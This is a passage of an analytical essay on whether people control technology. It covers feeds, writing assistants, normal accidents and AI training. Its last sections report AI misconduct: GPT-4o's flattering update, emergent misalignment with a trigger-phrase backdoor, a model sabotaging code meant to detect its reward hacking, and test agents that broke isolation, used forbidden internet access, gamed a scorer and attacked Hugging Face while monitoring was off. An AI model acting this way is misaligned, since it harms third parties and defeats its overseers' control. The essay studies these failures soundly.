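The first scan can also lead to a harder decision, because it gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. To be certain, the mother needed an amniocentesis, which Verbeek says caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. If the scan put the risk of Down's syndrome at one in 500, the test was twice as likely to cause a miscarriage as to find the syndrome. Verbeek infers from couples' willingness to take the test that many of them, without saying so, cared more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the danger of losing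 a healthy child.

This inference is uncertain, because couples may misunderstand the odds or simply follow their doctor's advice. Verbeek relies on other people's studies of pregnancy and on a newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. He doesn't measure how far anyone's values changed. He also grants that the scan can discourage abortion, since parents who have seen the fetus may become too attached to it to consider one. His best-supported claim is that the scan gives people decisions they couldn't face before, such as what to do about a harelip seen at 20 weeks.

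Verbeek goes further and attributes some of the intention behind such decisions to the person and machine together. But the scan can change what parents decide even if all the intentions belong to the parents and their doctors.

### The argument from shaped goals

Defenders of the instrumental view often point out that nobody forces people to use an app. If users keep opening it and get what they want from it, they seem to be in control of it. Mediation makes it possible to argue against this:

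1. A person controls a system only if the goals she uses it for are her own.
2. Many digital systems help to form the goals that people use them for.
3. Therefore, the fact that someone chooses to use such a system and gets what she wants from it does not prove that she controls it.

Suppose a hypnotist makes a guest crave lemonade and then hands her a glass. She chooses to drink it and enjoys it, but we would not say she controlled what she drank. Reverse adaptation, as Winner described it, can produce the same kind of satisfaction.

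Users' satisfaction seems to be poor evidence that they control a system when the system may have both created their wishes and fulfilled them. It does not follow that users whose goals a system has helped to form have no control at all. That stronger conclusion requires the further premise that a goal is not someone's own if anything else helped to form it. By that standard nobody has goals of their own, since everyone gets them partly from parents, friends, teachers and books.

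Verbeek rejects the stronger conclusion. He draws on the late work of the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that people in ancient Greece and Rome deliberately gave a certain style to their sexual conduct, rather than denying their desires or simply obeying them. Verbeek thinks people can treat technology in the same way. On his view, we can be free even though things shape us, because freedom is a way of relating to them. For example, parents can have the scan only to learn the due date. They can accept the estimate of risk to prepare for a child with health problems, but refuse the amniocentesis. They can also have every test, or none, as long as they have thought about the decisions the tests would require them to make.

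The philosopher Steven Dorrestijn applies Foucault's idea to products that influence behaviour. FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology*, a course text that draws on both philosophers, illustrates it with drivers who oppose speed cameras in the name of freedom. They overlook that their wish to drive fast is not simply their own free choice either, because airbags and anti-lock brakes make them feel safe, their cars can go at twice the speed limit, and the motorway is wide. The text concludes that since some influence is inevitable, people should design it well and with democratic support, for instance by fitting cars with automatic speed limiters.

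The example shows that a driver would still be influenced if the cameras disappeared, but not that a speed limiter is no worse for her freedom than a wide road. The road encourages her to speed and the limiter prevents it, so the limiter needs its own justification, such as the lives it saves. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), a blog article on Ihde and Verbeek, replies more cautiously that everyone involved in designing and using a technology has some influence over its moral significance. That is probably true, but having some influence is much less than having control.

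Verbeek's reply refutes the claim that people whose goals have been shaped cannot have control, but it does not refute the modest conclusion. It also works only for people who are aware of an influence and have an alternative to it. Parents know when they are having a scan, but someone reading a feed cannot see the posts that the ranking left out and may not think about them. Parents' alternatives are also limited, since Verbeek concedes that they have to accept the existence of screening as a fact. They can decide how to respond to it, but they cannot avoid having to decide.

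Other critics complain that mediation theory focuses on one person with one device and overlooks power. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, answer them with the example of people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. These people dispute the description, edit it, and show it to friends to check whether it seems true, so an apparently private exchange already involves public judgement. This is a good answer for a text the user can read, but it is less convincing for a feed, because the company can change the ranking at any time and readers have no text of the ranking to dispute.

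### Harmful shaping and ordinary learning

If influence on people's goals can be compatible with control, we need a way to distinguish harmful influence from the kind a good school has on its students. The design researcher Nynke Tromp classifies influences by their strength and visibility. FutureLearn's *Anticipating the Moral Dimensions of Technology-in-design* explains the four resulting types. A speed bump is coercive because it is strong and visible. A beep that reminds a driver to fasten her seat belt is persuasive because she notices it and can ignore it. A coffee machine in the hall is seductive because it gently encourages colleagues to chat without their noticing. A multi-storey building without a lift is decisive because its designers have determined that people will climb the stairs, without appearing to impose anything.

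Classifying influences by strength and visibility is useful to designers, but it does not separate harm from learning. Small children learn their first language through a very strong influence that they do not notice, and it greatly increases what they can do. An advertisement for a payday loan is visible and easy to ignore, yet it may lead someone to adopt a goal she will regret.

By a better criterion, shaping is compatible with control when the person would keep her new goal or belief after learning how she came by it and whose purposes it served, and when she could undo the change without undue difficulty if she rejected it. A woman who learns how her piano teacher got her to like Bach will normally go on liking Bach. But if she learns that her opinion of a politician comes from a feed that showed her only his opponents' posts, she has a reason to reconsider it.

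One weakness of this criterion is that the user must judge the change by standards the system may also have shaped. A gambler who spends every evening on a betting app may sincerely say he approves of it. It helps to ask what he thinks after some weeks away from the app, and whether it fits his plans for his work and family. But these questions cannot settle every case, because learning changes people's standards too. A law student may graduate with ambitions she would have disliked at eighteen, and it would be odd to give her earlier self a veto.

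Researchers can find out whether people notice an influence and whether its effects disappear when it stops, but nobody can directly observe what people would think if they understood everything that had influenced them.

### What feeds do to political views

The largest early experiments suggested that ranked feeds have little political effect. During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one selected and ordered by an algorithm. Guess and colleagues (2023) found that these users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

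That experiment could show only what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tests what happens when they start. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed before they were assigned, and the final sample was 4,965 people.

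Switching people to the ranked feed moved their opinions in a conservative direction. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, about 25 per cent of those assigned to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against about 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the ranked feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, which is small compared with how much people's opinions vary. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change. The effect seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents.

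Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people new to it began to follow some of the accounts they saw there. By the end, about 12 per cent of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who later turn the ranking off still see posts from these accounts because they still follow them.

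This could also explain the results from 2020, because Meta's users had been on ranked feeds before the experiment began. But the two studies concern different companies in different years. The researchers also could not rule out that the difference within their own study arose because people who choose a chronological feed react differently from people who accept the default. For most participants, they had to rely on self-reports of whether people had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85 per cent said they had done so all or most of the time.

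People use X partly to discover accounts, and each participant decided for herself whom to follow, so much of the change may have been ordinary learning. Whether a particular user would endorse that change depends on facts she had no way of knowing. For example, posts by news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the ranked one. The ranked feed therefore served users who wanted to keep up with the news badly, even if they enjoyed what they read.

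Gauthier and colleagues had to study X's ranking as it was, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed it without X's cooperation. They reported the experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, and had already described the method and results in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

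Researchers ran two ten-day experiments with 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, using an extension that altered participants' social media feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds were unchanged, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder.

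The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, so the true effects could be close to zero or almost twice the estimates. The preprint equates the changes with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that such a shift looks small but is meaningful in this field. The three-year comparison gives an idea of the size of the effect but may mislead about its duration, because the long-term trend reflects lasting changes, whereas the researchers took their final measurement the day after the study ended. The posts also affected how angry and sad people said they felt while scrolling, but that effect had gone by the final survey.

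The first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the second saw only 23 per cent more than its own, yet the two groups' feelings shifted by similar amounts. We therefore cannot use the results to predict how a larger or smaller change in the feed would affect users' feelings.

The finding most relevant to control is that 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. The rest guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. This makes the experiment more credible, because people who don't know what a study is testing can't easily tailor their answers to please the researchers. But it weakens Verbeek's reply, because these people had agreed to a study of their feeds and installed the software themselves, and they still could not tell what it was doing. Knowing that software ranks one's feed is not enough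 to take a stance on how it does so.

Hostility between the parties changed in Piccardi and colleagues' study of X but not in the other study, and the two tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause hostility. The other study compared X's ranking with a chronological feed, and those differ in many ways at once, including how much entertainment they contain. Together, the studies suggest that whoever sets the ranking could make users more or less hostile, but that X's ranking in 2023 did not measurably do so.

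### Writing with an assistant

An AI writing assistant suggests words that users publish as their own, whereas the posts in a feed carry other people's names. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested how this affects users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about social media's effect on society, on a page that looked like an online discussion. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested continuations of their text in grey. The researchers had set up the assistant to suggest text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

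As *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises the result, people with the pessimistic assistant were more likely than those who wrote alone to argue that social media is bad for society, and the optimistic assistant had the opposite effect. Convenience could explain this, since accepting a suggestion is the quickest way to finish five sentences. But *Reactive Writers* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that biased assistants can also shift the attitudes people hold after they finish writing, which convenience does not explain.

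The experiment covered one topic in one sitting, and many people have no firm opinion on that topic, which was what social media does to society. *When Stereotypes GTG* notes that weak attitudes are easier to change than deep-seated ones such as implicit biases, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same effect on someone's religion or view of abortion. Assistants can now write whole paragraphs, which may influence people more than single-word suggestions do.

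*Reactive Writers* studied how opinionated writing assistants influence the people who use them. People who write alone search their memory for something to say. With an opinionated assistant, they spend more of their effort judging and developing the ideas it suggests. They can reject every suggestion, but they can also find many sentences acceptable that they would never have thought of writing. For example, if the assistant suggests that social media makes teenagers lonely, a writer with no strong view may agree and add an example, without recalling a cousin who found his closest friends online.

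Removing the bias would not fully solve the problem. *Reactive Writers* points out that even seemingly neutral models have political and moral leanings, and that any assistant must suggest some arguments or framings over others. Verbeek's advice is more useful here than it was for feeds, because a writer can see the suggestions and easily change how she deals with them. For example, she could write down her own view before switching the assistant on.

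### Persuasion and skill

A chatbot can also argue with people openly. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. The second finding is more impressive because it concerns what people did, not just what they told a researcher. But a ratio alone doesn't show how many people changed their minds or how much they gave. People in an experiment have also agreed to hear the arguments, whereas many people would close a chatbot that asked them for money.

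Persuasion is not necessarily harmful. If a chatbot convinces someone with true statements and a sound argument, she has learned something, and she will probably stand by her new view when she finds out how the chatbot persuaded her. But the same system can argue for a good charity or a bad one, and the person it talks to may not know who chose the cause. An organisation that uses such a system can also hold far more conversations than a team of canvassers could.

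Other systems leave people's goals unchanged but reduce their ability to reach them unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at Polish clinics that had started to use AI to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. They compared examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI before and after the clinics introduced it, and found that the doctors detected growths in a smaller proportion of patients afterwards. The doctors seem to have lost some of their skill at searching, or some of the habit. However, the study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the decline.

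If the doctors did lose skill, Latour's test of imagining a device gone would now exaggerate what the AI had contributed, because removing it would leave the clinic worse off than before it had the AI. The loss of skill would also affect one of Nyholm's dimensions of control, the ability to stop using a thing altogether. A clinic that could once have switched the system off without loss would first have to retrain its doctors. The doctors' goals never changed, so they would have good reason to want the retraining if somebody told them about the decline. Individual doctors could easily miss it, because it shows up only in the records of hundreds of patients.

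### Settings that users control

Companies often answer worries about influence by pointing to the settings they offer, such as options to reject a recommendation or switch to another feed. These settings give users control only if they work as they appear to. In 2022 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied the buttons that let YouTube users reject videos and found that people often kept receiving recommendations similar to those they had rejected. YouTube has had years to change its software since then, so the finding may not describe how the buttons work in 2026, but it is a reason to test such buttons regularly.

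Gauthier and colleagues' data make it possible to check a different setting, X's chronological feed. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see with each setting. The chronological feed had a higher share of news than the ranked feed, fewer posts by political activists (about 22 per cent, against 27) and fewer by entertainment accounts (42 per cent, against 52). A user who chose it to see more news and less entertainment therefore got both.

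Switching to the chronological feed changes how X selects posts from then on, but it keeps the accounts a user followed while on the ranked feed, so she does not escape the effects of the ranking. Researchers compared the contents of people's chronological feeds after seven weeks. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts supplied about 60 per cent more of the posts for those who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had not. A user could remove accounts from her list in a few minutes, but to do that sensibly she would need to know which ones she had found through the ranking, and a year later she is unlikely to remember.

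Settings also help only the people who change them. The participants who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the others, more likely to have been to college, and more frequent users of X. We cannot tell whether the remaining three-quarters preferred the ranked feed or had never thought about the choice.

Piccardi and colleagues' extension shows that people need not depend entirely on the settings a company provides. In principle, a user could install similar software to rank her feed by rules she chose, but at present this has practical drawbacks. The extension worked only in two desktop browsers and took about three seconds to load the feed. It could rearrange only the posts that X had already sent, so the researchers had to take the hostile posts they wanted to add from other participants' feeds. It also sent each feed to a remote computer for sorting, so a user would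 have to trust whoever ran that computer as well as X.

People sometimes gain control without any settings. Longo and Kudina mention ride-share drivers who have learned to take advantage of Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, without ever seeing the algorithm. The drivers can do this because the fare is on their screens, so they can see how it changes when they try something. A person reading a feed can't experiment in the same way because she can't see which posts were left out. X could make this possible by showing her the two feeds side by side, which is how the researchers discovered what the ranking was doing.

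## Why designers stop understanding what they build

Two feeds side by side would show a user what X's ranking does, but not why it does it, and X's own engineers might be unable to explain that either. An old argument against control starts from cases like this:

1. A person controls a system only if she understands it.
2. Large technical systems are too complex for anyone to understand.
3. Therefore, nobody controls large technical systems.

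The conclusion follows only if "understand" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing everything about a system, the second premise is easy to defend, but the first implies that a driver who can't explain fuel injection doesn't control her car. If it means knowing enough to get what one wants from the system, the first premise is plausible, but the second needs evidence about particular systems.

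### Manifest and concealed complexity

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner disputes the belief that people know best what they make. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that geometry is certain because people draw its figures themselves, and that they can know a state in the same way because they make that too. Winner replies that a modern society divides knowledge of what it makes among specialists, who each know one or two things very well and have to take the rest on faith.

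He calls the result manifest social complexity, meaning that a society has so many specialised, interconnected parts that no one can comprehend the whole. Computers add concealed electronic complexity by moving connections that people once had to attend to inside a machine. When two clerks kept a bank's ledgers, someone had to see any discrepancy. Once a computer compares the ledgers, the bank may have fewer errors but also nobody who would recognise an unusual one.

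Winner considers two objections. One is that users don't need this knowledge. People can fly without knowing how an airline works, and not having to learn it leaves them free to do other things. Winner answers that such people are passive, since they have no influence over the design, operation or output of the systems around them. This is often true, but it concerns power more than understanding, since a passenger who studied aircraft engineering would still have no say in the timetable.

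The other objection is that new intellectual tools will make complex systems intelligible. Winner reports that he had found none that did. His example is the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who hoped a general systems theory would reunite the sciences by finding the same mathematical structures in physical, biological and social systems. Bertalanffy later complained that systems science had become one more academic specialty. The example is a good warning, but it shows only that by the 1970s one inventor was disappointed with one very ambitious tool.

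The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought nobody needs to understand the whole, because if each agency makes small changes and looks after its own concerns, bargaining between agencies will protect most of what matters. Winner asks what guarantees that these local adjustments will add up to a good result, and points to modern cities as evidence that they may not. Lindblom's strategy works best under the conditions Collingridge recommended, in which mistakes show up soon and are easy to correct. It protects less when a small change can do great damage before anyone reacts.

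Winner's most useful example is the German mobilisation of 1914. On 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the army to mobilise, then heard that Britain might keep France neutral and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke said it could not be done. The plan had taken a year to prepare and specified how many train axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Yet the historian Barbara Tuchman found evidence that the army could have halted it. If so, the Kaiser lost control because he didn't know whether the trains could be stopped, and so couldn't contradict Moltke. He could have done so without understanding how every train ran.

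### Programs and their programmers

A program may not do what its author wants, even when the computer obeys every instruction. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, noticed that programmers seem to have more control than any ruler. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver", and the computer obeys every law. But Weizenbaum (1975) also described a programmer who keeps patching a large program until it is a collection of processes whose interactions are "virtually fortuitous", and every further repair makes some other part collapse.

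He was more worried about large systems that institutions depend on. *The Limits of Computation* recounts his concern that systems meant to aid people's judgement had become indispensable even though their users no longer understood them. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that institutions therefore make decisions by rules that nobody can state any longer, and that people dare not change the rules because they can't tell what else a change would break. This entrenchment through ignorance is less serious where programmers can test a change on a copy of the system and undo it within minutes, which is now routine for much software, though not for every old system in a bank or tax office.

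Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, argued that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to how far people have to trust it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, rejected the belief that computers can do only what people program them to do. He argued that a programmer can set up a process that develops further and whose limits she does not know. Minsky saw this as an opportunity, whereas Winner asked what would prevent such a program from doing harm that its author could not foresee.

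### Opacity and the uses of ignorance

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defines precisely what it means for a process to be incomprehensible. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge, such as the steps that justify a result. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A long proof may be opaque to a student today but clear to her next year. A weather simulation that performs trillions of calculations is essentially opaque to every human, because nobody lives long enough to check them.

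This differs from the division of labour that Winner described. When scientists divide up a large project, somebody understands each part even if nobody grasps the whole, but some parts of a simulation are clear to no one. Alvarado (2021) adds in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations at all, so greater skill would not remove it. But opacity comes in degrees, as San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A scientist who cannot follow every step may still know which equations the simulation solves and where it is likely to go wrong.

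Even knowing every step a system takes would not be enough to understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that recorded the movement of every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a huge amount of tape but would not know where in it to find turbulence or temperature. To understand the water, she would need concepts that leave out most of the detail.

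People also control many things they don't understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Doctors used aspirin from 1899, but pharmacologists did not find out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Both groups had learned by trial what to do and what result to expect. The brewers controlled fermentation because they could reliably get the beer they wanted.

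This refutes the first premise if the premise requires complete understanding. It does not refute the weaker claim that people who don't understand a system can control it only in the kinds of conditions they have experienced. A brewer who works by recipe may not know what to do when a batch sours in an unusually warm autumn, while one who knows about microbes can work out what to change. In Nyholm's terms, understanding makes control more robust. Ignorance is therefore most dangerous in systems that often encounter new conditions or that people keep changing.

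### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow tried to identify which systems are dangerous in this way. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are linear if the parts affect one another in a familiar sequence, and complex if they do so in ways that operators did not plan and cannot readily see. Coupling is tight if one event quickly forces the next, and loose if people have time to wait, improvise or find a substitute.

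| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | most factories | dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | universities | nuclear plants, aircraft |

Perrow expected the worst trouble in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Small failures in these systems can combine in ways that baffle the operators, and spread before the operators work out what is happening. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system, even if it rarely happens. Complex interactions also require people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tight coupling requires central command and drilled responses, and he thought an organisation can't fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

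The failure of Amazon's cloud computing service on 19 and 20 October 2025 fits his description closely. Amazon traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of a database service in northern Virginia. Several copies of a program applied address plans independently, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer plan with an out-of-date one. Another copy was deleting old plans at that moment and deleted this one too. The database then had no address, and the software could not repair itself.

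The interactions were complex because two precautions, the spare copies and the clean-up, together caused the harm, though neither was faulty in ordinary conditions. The coupling was tight because other Amazon services needed the database immediately and had no substitute. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers lost track of many of them. When the database returned after about three hours, this system's backlog was so large that it stalled, and the engineers had no established procedure for restarting it. Full recovery took more than half a day.

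Not every large digital failure has this form. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The coupling was tight, but a single bad file caused the damage, and it acted the same way on every machine. Staged release, in which a company tries an update on a few machines first, works well against that kind of failure. It would have done little to prevent Amazon's failure, because the software had been running for a long time before the unlucky coincidence.

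Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no measure of complexity or coupling, and people can easily classify a system as complex after it has surprised them. Aircraft are also a difficult case for the theory. He classed them as complex and tightly coupled, the most dangerous combination, but in the following decades flying became much safer even as aircraft became more complex. Accident investigators examined each crash and manufacturers changed their designs, so people can at least prevent a normal accident from happening again.

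Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked how some organisations run dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. On a carrier, the crew rehearse constantly and report their own mistakes. At busy times, decisions pass from the highest-ranking people to those with the most relevant experience, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same crew can switch between central command and local judgement.

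The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Since there had been no accidental nuclear war, he expected the Berkeley researchers' theory to do well. Instead he found a series of near-accidents previously unknown to the public, some of which involved safety devices, and organisations that tended to play them down. His evidence shows that a good safety record can be due to luck, but not that the carriers' habits are useless. The two theories also agree more than the dispute between them suggests, since both imply that an organisation needs to hear from whoever notices something odd. Carrier crews also have an advantage over software companies, because they repeat the same operation thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly.

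### What developers choose when they train a model

People wrote every line of the incomprehensible programs Weizenbaum described, whereas what a large language model says depends on billions of numbers that are set by training rather than written by anyone. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the objectives, and training adjusts the numbers until the model does better on those objectives.

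OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training, which start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, and OpenAI says that choosing them is difficult.

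A developer can record every number in the finished model and every calculation it makes, which puts her in the position of Weinberg's owner with the tape. She also can't edit a model as she would a program. If a conventional program wrongly rejects applicants born in February, a programmer can find the line that handles dates. When a model flatters people, no single line causes it, so the developer has to change the training or the instructions and see what happens. This puts developers back in the brewer's position, except that their product changes every few months.

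### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The company soon found that the model had become sycophantic, which OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This interaction between training signals resembles the complex interactions Perrow described. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Its first statement, which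 *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, had mentioned only too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. But none of the tests the company ran before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave their unease less weight than an aircraft carrier's crew would have. It relied on the favourable numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

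By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had failed to understand and monitor the model adequately before the release, but it could still intervene and reverse the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post with the same title as OpenAI's own, the programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality. The comparison fits the repair better than the diagnosis, because an engineer can usually reproduce an outage and find its cause, whereas OpenAI could only say which changes had probably contributed.

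### Narrow training and broad misconduct

An experiment can separate causes that a product update combines. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security weakness without saying so. None of the examples discussed ethics or any other subject outside programming. The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

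The researchers classed about 20 per cent of the model's answers as misaligned. Some praised Nazi leaders, for instance, or recommended that AI systems enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Before publishing, the researchers asked colleagues in the field to rate how surprising each result on a list of possible results would be. The colleagues rated the real ones as highly surprising, so experts outside the team had failed to predict them too.

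Two variations help explain what happened. In one, the training examples contained the same weak code, but the user said she needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned. The code itself was therefore not the cause, and the original model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply it. In the other variation, the weak code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model behaved well until a question included the phrase, so a developer who did not know the phrase could have tested the model at length without discovering the misalignment.

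The 20 per cent figure depends on the questions asked, and the rate was much lower on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. It also measures only a model's answers, which may differ from its actions if it had access to real systems. But later work has confirmed the effect. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to about half of cases with a newer model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), reports rates of up to 40 per cent in models trained on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The effect appeared in three families of models, and even in a model with only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

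Developers would not deliberately train a product on such examples, but a model can also pick up bad habits from ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers had made the cheating likely by telling the model about ways to do it, so the figure is not an estimate for normal products. They also found that simply telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

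OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo the kind of misalignment Betley and colleagues had produced. Developers could therefore correct the fault quickly once they had seen it, but they had no theory that would have given them a reason to look for it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning that they pursued a task over many steps using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another and without internet access. It had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

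About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

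OpenAI calls the attack primarily an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so much of the activity could not have improved their scores. The attack arose from a mistaken belief about the scorer that the agents passed on to one another, so nobody could have predicted it from the scorer alone.

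OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents gaining forbidden access to the internet. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an investigation and repaired the affected service. The repair wiped the message board, but the leaders responsible did not know what the board had been, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. Citing a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already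 done so.

Control failed on three of Nyholm's dimensions. The agents' conduct did not fit their instructions, the people in charge did not understand what their own colleagues had seen, and monitoring was inadequate. The monitoring failure was the most avoidable. OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, and flags signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI itself estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though the company had improved the software with the incident in mind. OpenAI could still intervene and stop the agents. It began shutting down the tests on the day of the alert and later paused some of its training. But this ability did not help Hugging Face while nobody knew there was anything to stop.

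Opacity therefore explains less of this case than one might expect. Many agents wrote in plain English that what they were doing was probably outside their task, and anyone who had read these notes in early July would have understood enough to act. The late-May observation also failed to reach the right people. Winner described a similar failure, in which an official evaluation of the American bombing of North Vietnam found that analysts had counted damaged bridges in one set of reports and assessed the war in the south in another, without connecting the two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the missed warnings, while CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the company's conclusion that it had failed at alignment, the work of giving models suitable aims, as much as at security.

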